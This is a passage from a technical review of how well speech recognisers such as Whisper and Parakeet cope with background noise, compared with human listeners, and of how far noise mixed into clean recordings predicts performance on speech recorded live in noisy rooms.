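Removing the noise before recognition may help, but it can also increase errors. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Parakeet and Whisper recognised the original noisy speech more accurately than speech processed by any of the noise-removal programs they tested. They think this is because the recognisers' training data included noisy recordings but not the distortions that such programs introduce. Developers who add noise removal should therefore measure the WER with and without it, even if the processed speech sounds better.

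### What Whisper's encoder keeps

Noisy training data could teach a recogniser to discard background sound or to make use of it. If an encoder discarded the background completely, clean and noisy versions of the same sentence would produce the same vectors. Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found that Whisper's encoder retains a great deal of information about background sounds. They tested this in three steps:

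1. They ran Whisper on ESC-50 clips containing everyday sounds, without changing the model.
2. They collected the vectors from each of the encoder's 32 layers.
3. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify which of 50 kinds of sound had produced the vectors.

The classifier is linear, so it only multiplies the numbers in the vectors by weights and adds them up. If it succeeds, the vectors already contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. With the vectors from Whisper's last layer, a linear classifier reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing.

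In the other recognisers, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, which suggests that these layers mainly encode speech and lose information about the background. Whisper's deeper layers kept this information, and the other recognisers retained some of it across their layers as a whole. When the researchers combined all the layers, accuracy was 90.2% for Whisper, 82.2% for HuBERT XL and 78.5% for the robust version of wav2vec 2.0.

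Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and then recognises the words in a way that depends on that type. To check this, they added each type of sound to LibriSpeech and measured how much the WER rose as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20 dB to −10 dB. Sounds the classifier identified easily tended to cause a smaller rise. Whisper was seldom robust to sounds the classifier could not identify, but some easily identified sounds still caused many errors. The researchers expected such exceptions because some noises overlap heavily with speech.

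The experiment is good evidence that Whisper encodes information about background sounds, but weaker evidence that it uses that information. The classifier was trained on sounds without speech, so its accuracy doesn't show how much background information remains when someone is talking. The link between identification and robustness could also come from the sounds themselves. A high-pitched beep is easy to identify and to separate from a voice, whatever the recogniser does internally. Some ESC-50 clips are also mostly silence, so they cover fewer words.

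A more direct test would be to remove the background information from the encoder's vectors while keeping the speech information, then measure whether this raises WER in noise. Gong and colleagues do not generalise from Whisper. They still consider it practical to train a recogniser to ignore noise when data is limited, and present Whisper as proof that another approach can work.

### Published scores for current recognisers

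NVIDIA's *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) gives WERs for two recognisers released that year, tested on LibriSpeech test-clean with added music and noise from MUSAN.

| SNR | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Canary-1B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dB | 1.92% | 2.18% |
| 50 dB | 1.92% | 2.16% |
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

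The two stay within 0.3 points of each other down to 0 dB, then differ by more than seven points at −5 dB. A test that ended at 0 dB would have missed almost all of the difference. Even at −5 dB, both get most of the words right, so the test doesn't go far enough to find their 50% points.

Canary's WER is slightly lower at 25 dB than at 100 dB. The paper suggests that Canary benefits from a little noise because its training data contained noisy recordings. The improvement is about 90 fewer word errors across all of test-clean, and a single transcript with repeated text at 100 dB could account for it. Counting the errors in each utterance would show whether the improvement is widespread.

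The model card for Parakeet, NVIDIA's *parakeet-tdt-0.6b* (2025), also gives results for other kinds of speech, with noise from the same collection.

| Speech | Clean | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 3.6% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| TED talks | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
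| Company earnings calls | 11.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| AMI meetings | 11.3% | 14.0% | 17.6% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of eight test sets | 6.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 19.9% |

Noise at 5 dB adds 0.7 points to the word error rate on test-clean, 2.5 on test-other and 6.3 on the meetings. A small rise on test-clean therefore does not guarantee a small rise for other speakers, even when they are also reading audiobooks.

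However, difficult speech isn't always more sensitive to noise. The earnings calls and the meetings have almost the same clean WER, yet noise at 5 dB adds only 1.6 points to the WER for the calls. Meetings have several speakers and overlapping speech, which may leave the recogniser with fewer usable cues when noise is added.

NVIDIA included both LibriSpeech and AMI in the training data, so neither set is completely unfamiliar to the model. The results also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 2022 curves, because MUSAN's music and noises differ from white noise and restaurant noise. They show that a current recogniser can keep its WER below 5% on easy speech at 0 dB, but they don't show how much recognisers have improved since the Whisper test.

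### Scores that measure something else

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) covers recognisers from several other companies on African-accented English. It includes a comparison headed "Noise Robustness", with these average WERs:

| Recogniser | Developer | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Chirp V3 | Google | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | OpenAI | 33.6% |
| Whisper Large-v3 | OpenAI | 33.8% |
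| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | NVIDIA, with a Qwen language model | 41.2% |
| Voxtral | Mistral | 43.5% |

The averages come from three groups of recordings labelled "SIL", "Short" and "Int.SIL", not from a series of SNRs, so they can't show how quickly a recogniser loses accuracy as noise increases. For the same reason, a WER of 32% here doesn't contradict Parakeet's 4.8% in a different test at 0 dB. The table may also contain a copying error, because GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 2.0 Flash have identical WERs in two of the three groups.

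*Less is More* (2024) measures how much text recognisers invent when given 48 hours of MUSAN audio without speech. Whisper Large-v3 produced 114.8 characters per minute and the first Canary produced 70.8, or 95.6 when trained without background sounds. Lower is better, but some of the audio contains singing, so some of the characters may not be invented. Because there is no speech to transcribe, these results can't be used to predict how many spoken words either recogniser would miss in noise.

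Some of the newest benchmarks have moved away from noise at fixed SNRs. *Mega-ASR* (2026) focuses on combinations of noise, distance, echoes, device distortion and lost audio, so its scores reflect several problems at once. *Back to Basics* (2026) introduces WildASR, a multilingual benchmark based on real human speech. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) uses 10,058 WildASR utterances in clean, clipped, telephone, distant, echoing and "noise gap" versions. These versions don't form a series of noise levels, so the results can't be turned into a degradation curve.

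## Comparing recognisers with human listeners

In heavy enough noise nobody can make out the words, so a high WER alone does not show that the recogniser is at fault. Suppose a recogniser gets 60% of the words wrong at −10 dB. If people who hear the same recordings also get 60% wrong, the noise has probably covered most of the sound needed to identify the words. If they get only 20% wrong, the recogniser is missing speech that is still audible.

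*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* points out that unclear speech and labelling mistakes also cause unavoidable errors, and that their effect differs between datasets. The paper therefore compares OpenAI's Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. Four services that used only people had word error rates a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and a fifth, whose transcribers had help from a computer, had a rate 1.15 points lower. The recordings did not cover a series of SNRs, so the comparison can't show whether increasing noise reduces people's accuracy as quickly as Whisper's.

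A recogniser can make fewer errors than human listeners in noise. De Oliveira and colleagues gave people and recognisers the same noisy recordings, at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB. People had an average WER of 14.4% and the recogniser Parakeet had 5.0%, so most of the words people missed were still recoverable from the sound and the context.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear read speech, and fell further behind in noise. Without noise, the best recogniser got 0.72% of spoken digit strings wrong, while listeners got 0.009% wrong.

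### British listeners against Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The tests used speech-shaped noise and pub noise at several SNRs, and recordings of people speaking with and without a face mask. A mask mainly weakens sound above 1,000 Hz, according to *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise*, so it removes some of the detail that distinguishes consonants.

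The listeners did better than both versions of wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Whisper. Whisper Large-v3 did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the researchers found no significant difference, though a small one could still exist.

OpenAI's own test had shown an earlier Whisper ahead of 14 other recognisers in heavy pub noise. Evidently, a recogniser can outperform others in such noise without outperforming people. One possible reason is that people are better at using the quiet moments in pub noise, or at following one voice among several. Neither skill would help in speech-shaped noise. The comparison doesn't show which skill matters more.

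Chodroff says in the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* that each word in the test sentences was hard to predict from the words before it. Whisper's advantage in speech-shaped noise is therefore unlikely to come only from predicting words from context. However, Whisper large-v3 learned from more than 500 years of speech, while people reach a similar level in a few years of childhood.

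### Equal scores, different mistakes

A recogniser and a person can get the same number of words wrong but make different errors. If a speaker says "the boy carried a heavy basket", a listener might write "the boy carried a", and a recogniser might output "the boy married a heavy bandit". Both have a WER of 33%, but the listener only left out two words, while the recogniser replaced two words and changed the meaning of the sentence.

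Patman and Chodroff found that human listeners and recognisers made different kinds of errors. According to the University of Zurich, the listeners almost always wrote grammatical text, but often only a fragment of the sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 frequently produced gibberish. Whisper tended to produce complete, grammatical sentences but filled the gaps with wrong information.

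*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Only Whisper matched or exceeded the accuracy of human listeners, but its responses differed substantially from theirs, especially at lower SNRs. Whisper might therefore give a teacher a fair estimate of how many of a student's words people would understand in noise, but it would be less reliable for identifying which words to practise.

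It is less certain how far down the SNR scale Whisper keeps up with human listeners. Kim and colleagues give no limit in their abstract, but Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, describes their result as holding only at favourable SNRs.

Aldholmi's own experiment used 40 Arabic sentences, half of them commands and half questions, with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 sighted people with normal hearing, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss, who took off their hearing aids. All three groups mostly left out words they could not identify, whereas Whisper mostly substituted or inserted words. Deletions made up about half of the sighted listeners' errors but only about 16% of Whisper's. This agrees with the account of the British experiment and with other evidence that Whisper invents text in noise.

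The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people or recognisers cope better with heavy noise. At −10 dB, Aldholmi gives an overall WER of 40% for sighted listeners and 45% for Whisper, and concludes that recognisers lose accuracy more steeply than people, but the results for the two sentence types suggest the opposite.

| WER at −10 dB | Commands | Questions | Overall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
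| Blind listeners | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners | 32% | 18% | 40% |
| Whisper | 25% | 20% | 45% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 49% | 26% | 75% |

An overall WER should lie between the WERs for commands and questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of group and SNR, the published overall figure is exactly their sum, so it may be about twice as high as it should be. The exception is the sighted listeners at −10 dB. If 32% and 18% are correct for them, they did slightly worse than Whisper. Aldholmi also found no significant difference between the recognisers and the sighted listeners across the four SNRs. The blind listeners' advantage is clearer, since their error rates are well below everyone else's in both sets of figures.

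### The speech reception threshold

Comparing two scores at one SNR works badly when both are close to 0% or 100%. Hearing researchers often avoid this problem by measuring the speech reception threshold (SRT), the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. A lower threshold means better hearing in noise.

In a typical test with a person, the tester plays a sentence in noise, asks the listener to repeat it and counts the correct words. If the listener got most of them right, the next sentence has a lower SNR, and if not, a higher one. After a few dozen sentences, the SNR settles near the threshold. With a recogniser, the tester can run all the sentences at many SNRs, plot the share of correct words and read off the SNR at which 50% are correct.

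Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, compared several sizes of Whisper with human listeners, using sentences that clinics traditionally use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable US English sentences without room effects such as echoes (the "anechoic" condition), the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse with German speech, which means the speech had to be about three times as strong relative to the noise. With German speech in reverberant rooms, the gap between the model and human listeners was at least 5.9 dB, a factor of nearly four.

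To translate decibels into words, the tester needs to know how steep the curve is. Suppose that the share of correct words follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises by 10 percentage points per decibel at its midpoint. At an SNR that is d decibels below the threshold, the share of correct words is

1 / (1 + e^(0.4 × d))

At the SNR where Whisper got half the English words right, it would get about 12% of the German ones. In a room where a person got half the words right, Whisper would get no more than about 9%. Both figures would be lower if the curve of accuracy against SNR were steeper.

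Part of the gap in reverberant rooms may come from the language rather than the echoes. If German put Whisper at the same 4.9 dB disadvantage there, only about 1 dB of the minimum gap would remain. The paper makes a similar adjustment for language to estimate that the largest model could do better than people with normal hearing on US English without echoes. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the mild impairment that Hoffner and colleagues found when they tested US English directly. The predictability of the sentences may explain the conflict, but the direct measurement is stronger evidence.

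Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes a similar result, in which modern recognisers ranged from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners. Whisper Large-v3 did better against the British listeners, but the studies used different sentences and different versions of the recognisers, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

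### Using a recogniser in place of listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers of hearing aids or noise-removal software would like to use a recogniser instead. The best recogniser for this purpose is the one whose WER rises and falls most closely with the number of words that people get wrong, even if another recogniser has a lower WER.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested this with 20 listeners and 30 recordings. The recordings averaged 11 seconds, and each contained several loosely connected sentences. There were seven versions of each recording: clean, noisy, and the noisy version processed by each of five noise-removal programs. Every listener transcribed three recordings from each version. The table includes NCSN++M, the program with the lowest human WER, and SGMSE+, the one with the highest. As elsewhere in the study, WER was capped at 100% for each file. The last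 column gives the correlation with human scores over all seven versions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Listener | Clean | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | – |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 40.3% | 0.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% | 0.79 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 0.93 |
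| Whisper Base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 0.97 |
| Whisper Large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% | 0.97 |

NCSN++M made speech harder for people to understand, but it cut QuartzNet's WER from 41.8% to 28.8%, so a developer who relied on QuartzNet would conclude that the program helps listeners a lot. Parakeet and the Whisper models in the table also did worse with NCSN++M, and Parakeet's results put all seven versions in the same order as the listeners' results. The researchers attribute this agreement to large amounts of noisy training data and a built-in ability to model language.

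The same strengths can hide damage to the sound. Noise raised the listeners' WER by 9.5 percentage points but Parakeet's by only 2.0, so a tester who used Parakeet as a stand-in for people would greatly underestimate the noise's effect on them. Adding a fixed correction would not solve this, because the gap varied. The listeners' WER was 8.6 to 9.5 points above Parakeet's for five of the seven versions, but only 1.9 points above for clean speech and 4.4 after SGMSE+.

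Whisper Base came much closer to the human WER in noise, at 14.6%. The paper says Parakeet and Whisper did better than the listeners in every setting, but Whisper Base did not in noise or after SGMSE+. It may have missed different words from the listeners, so its similar score doesn't make it a model of human hearing.

De Oliveira and colleagues also used ESTOI, a program that predicts how intelligible speech is by comparing it with the clean original. ESTOI scored the unprocessed noisy speech at 56% and the output of the noise-removal programs at 71% to 74%. The researchers take differences between ESTOI's scores and recognisers' results as a sign that recognisers can use context to compensate for leftover noise. But the listeners' results also differed from ESTOI's scores, since they understood the noisy version better than any processed one. People also use context to fill gaps. ADAPT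 Centre's *New Research Explores How AI 'Restores' Missing Sounds in Speech* describes phonemic restoration, in which listeners "hear" a missing sound because the surrounding words suggest it.

Whether help from context is a flaw therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure. To find out which version people will understand best, the tester should prefer a recogniser that uses context roughly as people do. The amount of noise left in the signal has to be measured acoustically, because a transcript can be correct even when the sound is noisy.

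The high correlations also cover a narrow range of conditions. Five of the seven versions are outputs of noise-removal programs, and only one is plain noisy speech, with all its SNRs averaged together. The study shows that some recognisers can rank noise-removal programs roughly as people do, but not that their degradation curves have the same shape as a human one. A tester who needs the curves to match could give a few listeners the same sentences as the recogniser at three or four SNRs and compare the results before relying on the recogniser for the remaining tests.

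### What makes a comparison fair

People and recognisers should be tested on the same recordings. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that people got 80% of key words right at 0 dB, while machine transcripts had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. A score for key words is not comparable with a WER. The study also had only nine volunteers and took some human results, including those for speech in noise, from earlier studies. It is therefore weak evidence against the studies in which Whisper matched or beat people.

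*Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* shows a better way to use published human scores. The researchers tested Whisper on speech that imitates the sound of an auditory implant. Earlier studies with people differed in their sentences, noise, sound processing and amount of practice, so the researchers ran Whisper again under the conditions of two of those studies, one with speech-shaped noise and the other with two background talkers.

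The choice of test material can favour either the recogniser or the listeners. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compares Whisper with 75 people on the last words of 300 sentences without added noise. Some endings were easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and others were not. Compared with the last word alone, the full sentence helped people only when the ending was highly predictable, but it helped Whisper somewhat in every case. People did better than Whisper on the isolated words. A test with single words may therefore make Whisper look worse than it would be at transcribing whole sentences. *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise* (Cooke, Barker and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme case, a test with 613 one-syllable words chosen because they were easy to confuse with others.

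**Replays and practice.** A recogniser receives the whole recording as a file, and many can use later sounds to interpret earlier ones. Aldholmi let people replay each sentence as often as they liked to give them similar access, but acknowledges that replays also let them learn and guess. De Oliveira and colleagues allowed replays too. A single hearing is the better comparison for live conversation, unlike professional transcription, where replays are more suitable. Listeners also adapt to distorted speech as they hear more of it. *The time course of adaptation to distorted speech* (Cooke, Scharenborg and Meyer, 2022) studies this in detail. The order of the conditions should therefore vary between listeners, so that the same condition doesn't always benefit most from practice.

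Combining several people's answers lowers the error rate much further. Lippmann describes a test with artificially degraded digit strings in which individual listeners got 0.105% wrong and a majority vote of three got 0.01% wrong. A vote is a good way to find out what was audible, but comparing it with a single run of a recogniser favours the people, because a vote overestimates how well one person would do.

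Noise causes more trouble for people listening in a second language, as *Consonant identification in noise by native and non-native listeners* confirms for Dutch listeners. Patman and Chodroff's native British listeners were therefore a demanding standard for a test in English. De Oliveira and colleagues describe their 20 listeners only as having "diverse backgrounds", so a group of native speakers might have narrowed Parakeet's lead. The speaker's accent also matters. In the experiment with 300 sentences, Whisper made more errors on Spanish-accented than on US-accented English. Listeners who know an accent well would be harder to beat than listeners who have never heard it.

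Motivation also affects the result. Listeners in the digit test earned bonuses for making fewer errors. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured ordinary work instead. The researchers added a set of telephone conversations to a commercial transcription company's weekly load without comment, and a second transcriber corrected the first one's text as usual. The professionals' error rate on informal calls was almost double their rate on the other calls, so even trained people doing the same job have no single WER.

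**Scoring rules.** Correcting listeners' spelling can halve their error rate on texts full of company names, according to Lippmann. A recogniser with a fixed vocabulary can't make spelling mistakes, so leaving listeners' misspellings uncorrected would count them as hearing errors. Spelling corrections should cover only words the listener clearly heard.

Leaving blanks can also raise a listener's WER. Suppose that a person and a recogniser both get 90 words of a 100-word passage right and are unsure of the same ten. The person leaves them out, which counts as ten deletions. The recogniser guesses and gets three right, which leaves seven substitutions, so its WER is 7% against the person's 10%. De Oliveira and colleagues asked listeners to mark speech they could not understand, so guessing may account for some of Parakeet's lead in noise, though probably not all of it. Even if every human error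 had been a blank, the listeners would have needed to guess about two-thirds of those words correctly to reach 5.0%. Asking listeners to write their best guess for every word would remove most of the advantage from guessing.

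## How well added noise stands in for real acoustic conditions

Unlike the speakers in a noise test, people who use a recogniser in a pub speak during the noise, often some distance from the microphone and in a room with hard walls. The test's results apply to them only if these differences matter little or affect all recognisers alike.

Noise tests have three degrees of realism. The least realistic adds artificial noise, such as white noise, to clean speech. A more realistic test adds noise recorded in a real place. Both produce mixed noisy speech, in which the speech is the same as in the clean recording. The most realistic test uses recorded noisy speech, in which people speak in a noisy place and the microphone records their speech and the noise together.

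### From artificial noise to recorded noise

Noise recorded in a real place has that place's spectrum, changes in loudness and often voices. These properties can change both the WER and the ranking of recognisers at the same SNR. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) provide indirect evidence in *NOPE-HYPE* about which of these properties matter. They trained two large speech models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, to translate spoken English into Hindi, and added different noises to the 50 hours of training speech. The models' WERs are high because a correct translation counts as wrong if it differs from the reference.

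| Noise added in training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.7% | 44.7% |
| Pink noise | 57.0% | 43.1% |
| Recordings of 12 places | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| Computer imitations of such places | 55.5% | 42.2% |

Training with Gaussian noise, a form of white noise, gave worse results than training without noise, while training with recordings of real places helped slightly. In a separate comparison on noisy speech, SeamlessM4T had a WER of 46.5% after training with noise that imitated only the average spectrum of the noise in real places. Adding changes in loudness, sudden sounds and background chatter to the imitated noise lowered the WER to 44.6%.

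The differences are small and concern training, so they don't show how misleading a test with white noise would be. They do suggest that white noise lacks something present in real acoustic conditions, and that giving it the right spectrum supplies only part of what is missing.

### What changes when people speak in the noise

In a real room, the microphone picks up reflections of the speech from the walls and furniture, as well as the direct speech and the noise:

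y[t] = h[0] × s[t] + h[1] × s[t−1] + h[2] × s[t−2] + … + n[t]

Here s is the speech, n is the noise and y is the recording. Each value of h gives the strength of the speech that arrives after a particular delay. Together the values make up the room's impulse response, which is roughly what a microphone would record if somebody clapped once. In an ordinary mixed test, h[0] is 1 and all the other values are zero.

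The speech also changes, because people raise their voices in noise without meaning to. Researchers call this the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, the French doctor who described it in 1911. Speech typically gets 3 to 6 dB louder for every 10 dB of extra noise. Pitch rises too, vowels get longer, and more of the voice's power moves to higher frequencies.

Suppose someone speaks at 60 dB in a room with 50 dB of noise, which gives an SNR of 10 dB. If the noise rises to 70 dB and the speaker gets 5 dB louder for each 10 dB increase in noise, the speech reaches 70 dB and the SNR falls to 0 dB. A tester who added the louder noise to the speaker's ordinary voice would be testing at −10 dB. Using an SNR measured in the real place corrects this error, but the mixed speech still has the pitch and spectrum of a calm voice. People usually find Lombard speech (speech produced in noise) easier to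 understand than ordinary speech at the same SNR, but it may not be easier for a recogniser, particularly if the speaker is close to shouting and the training data contained little shouting.

**Distance.** As a speaker moves away from the microphone, the direct sound gets weaker and reflections make up more of what the microphone receives. This reverberation smears each speech sound over the ones that follow. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the reflections grow by the same factor. The SNR doesn't reveal the problem either, because reflected speech usually counts as speech power.

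**Conversation.** People in conversation hesitate, restart sentences and interrupt each other. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) gives WERs for LibriSpeech audiobooks and for meetings recorded with headset microphones, which largely remove the effect of distance. Whisper Large-v3 had a WER of 2.2% on LibriSpeech and 19.0% on the meetings, while a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech had 1.8% and 28.4%. Neither set had added noise, so a change in the kind of speech was enough to reverse the models' ranking. Overlapping speech is also a problem because in a noise test, every background voice counts as interference, but in a meeting, both people talking at once may belong in the transcript.

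**Phone processing.** Many phones suppress noise, level the volume and compress the audio before a recogniser receives it. A tester who adds noise to a finished recording skips this stage, so the phone never processes the speech and noise together. The processing can also make recognition worse, as noise-removal programs did for Parakeet and Whisper.

### CHiME-3: the same sentences, mixed and live

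The CHiME-3 challenge of 2015 provided both speech mixed with noise and speech recorded in noisy places for the same task. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) compared how well the challenge systems did on each kind in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*.

Twelve American speakers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. The tablet had six microphones and was 20 to 50 cm from the speaker's mouth. The organisers made a mixed version of each development and test sentence in three steps:

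1. They recorded the same sentence in a soundproof booth.
2. They delayed the speech slightly for each microphone, to match the speaker's position in the live recording.
3. They estimated the noise in the live recording and added it to the booth speech at the same SNR.

The two versions therefore had the same words, nearly the same noise and the same SNR. These are the WERs of the organisers' two baseline recognisers, using one microphone.

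| Recogniser | Development, live | Development, mixed | Test, live | Test, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 18.7% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 21.6% |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 14.3% | 33.4% | 21.5% |

On the development set, mixed speech predicted the Gaussian mixture model's WER exactly and the neural network's fairly well (the Gaussian mixture model is an older statistical method). On the test set, the neural network made 55% more errors on live speech than on mixed speech. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the test-set speakers, who spoke less intelligibly in the noisy places than in the booth. The development-set speakers spoke about equally clearly in both.

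Each set had only four speakers, so a few people's habits can determine whether a mixed test predicts the live WER. Faulty microphones may also have contributed to the difference between the mixed and live WER, since the mixed version did not reproduce the faults. When the organisers left out the live test clips with detected faults, the winning team's WER fell from 5.8% to 4.7%.

The speakers also adjusted to their surroundings, which measurements of the noise alone would not have shown. The buses were much quieter than the other places, but speech recorded on them did not have a clearly better SNR. People may have lowered their voices there because other passengers were sitting close by.

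### Whether mixed speech ranked the systems correctly

Speech mixed with noise was a better guide to how recognisers ranked than to their word error rates. One team tested five neural networks on the noisy speech without removing the noise first.

| Neural network | Test, live | Test, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 21.1% | 14.5% |
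| Convolutional, 2 layers | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| Network in network | 18.5% | 12.8% |

The five networks rank in the same order on live speech and mixed speech. The best network made 20% fewer errors than the worst on live speech and 23% fewer on mixed speech, so the mixed test also predicted the size of the improvement. But one team trained all five on the same data, and they share many strengths and weaknesses. Whisper and Parakeet differ much more from each other, so their order could be harder to predict.

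The ranking did not hold for beamforming methods, which combine the signals from the tablet's microphones. They use small differences in the sound's arrival time at each microphone to strengthen sound from the speaker's direction. The table gives development-set WERs for the same type of recogniser after different kinds of beamforming.

| Method | Live | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% |
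| MVDR | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Delay-and-sum with Simmer's filter | 12.8% | 14.1% |
| Delay-and-sum with Zelinski's filter | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% |

MVDR was the best method on mixed speech but barely helped on live speech. It removes as much sound as it can without altering sound from the speaker's exact direction. All the speech in the mixed version came from that direction because the organisers had simulated only a delay. In a real place, early reflections shift the apparent direction of the voice, so MVDR cancels part of the speech. A developer who chose a method by the mixed results would have got a WER of 18.2% in real use instead of 10.7%.

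Methods for removing reverberation, by contrast, helped on live speech but made less difference or even did harm on mixed speech, because the mixed speech had no reverberation to remove. Vincent and colleagues conclude that, with these and a few other exceptions, an improvement on mixed speech predicts the relative improvement on live speech.

A test on mixed speech can also miss a difference that appears on live speech. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) compares two ways of preparing CHiME-3 audio for a recogniser. On mixed test speech, the WERs were close, at 9.7% for standard filterbank features and 10.0% for a method called FDLP. On live test speech, FDLP had a WER of 12.0%, compared with 14.0% for the filterbank features. The development set showed the same pattern, so the discrepancy is probably not due to chance.

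Live speech was not always harder to recognise than mixed speech. After delay-and-sum beamforming, another team's recogniser had a WER of 20.2% on live test speech and 23.9% on mixed. Adding the same number of points to every system's mixed score would therefore not have given all the live scores.

Vincent and colleagues also introduced CHiME-4, which uses the same recordings but allows fewer microphones in testing. *Mixture to Beamformed Mixture* (2025) tests a noise-removal method on CHiME-4's 1,320 mixed and 1,320 live test utterances, and notes that they contain only weak reverberation. According to *ctPuLSE* (2024), researchers keep using CHiME-4 because none of the many other datasets checked for that paper combines mixed and live speech, matching recordings from a close microphone, a set-up for speech recognition and a single target speaker.

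Much of the direct evidence on whether mixed noise predicts live noise therefore comes from 12 people reading newspaper sentences to a nearby tablet. Vincent and colleagues checked rankings of recognisers from about 2015. These rankings don't show whether mixed speech would rank current recognisers correctly for a conversation across a room.

### Adding the room as well as the noise

A tester can make mixed speech more realistic by applying a room's impulse response before adding noise. Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2017), in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, tested this in an apartment in Italy. Four American speakers read 272 *Wall Street Journal* sentences from various positions in the living room and again in a recording studio. The researchers measured an impulse response for every position and applied it to the studio speech.

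With a single ceiling microphone, the best of six recognisers had a WER of 12.0% on live speech and 13.2% on the simulated version. The six recognisers, whose live WERs ranged from 12.0% to 62.2%, ranked in the same order on both. The order also held when the researchers combined six microphones and when they picked the best of five microphones for each sentence.

The match was closer than on the CHiME-3 test set, perhaps because the simulation used impulse responses measured in the real room. The experiment supports using measured impulse responses to simulate a room. But it concentrated on reverberation, and people in a fairly quiet apartment have little reason to raise their voices, so it provides little evidence about the Lombard effect.

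Measuring a response for every position takes a lot of work, so the team also calculated responses from the living room's dimensions, treating it as an empty box. With the calculated responses, the WER was 15.3%, or 28% more errors than on live speech, so a crude simulation can make a recogniser look worse than it is.

Newer simulation software does better. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) applied measured and simulated impulse responses of the same office to speech from 15 people. The mean WER of 15 leading recognisers was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The difference for individual recognisers ranged from −2.5 to 2.8 points, which is small compared with the 25 points between the best and the worst. Seven of the eight authors work for Treble Technologies, which makes acoustic simulation software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

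Both versions are still mixed speech, made from recordings of the 15 people reading in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all reflections. The researchers set every recording to the same level. The comparison shows that simulated rooms can replace measured ones, but it can't show whether either predicts the WER for people speaking live in that office.

### Reverberation and noise together

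The same benchmark shows how much a test can leave out if it doesn't simulate a room's acoustics. The researchers placed the speech in simulated living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants, at an average of four metres from the microphone, and added up to two noise sources. The table gives WERs for the 15 recognisers.

| Condition | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no added noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
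| Distant, 14 dB or above | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Distant, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Distant, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

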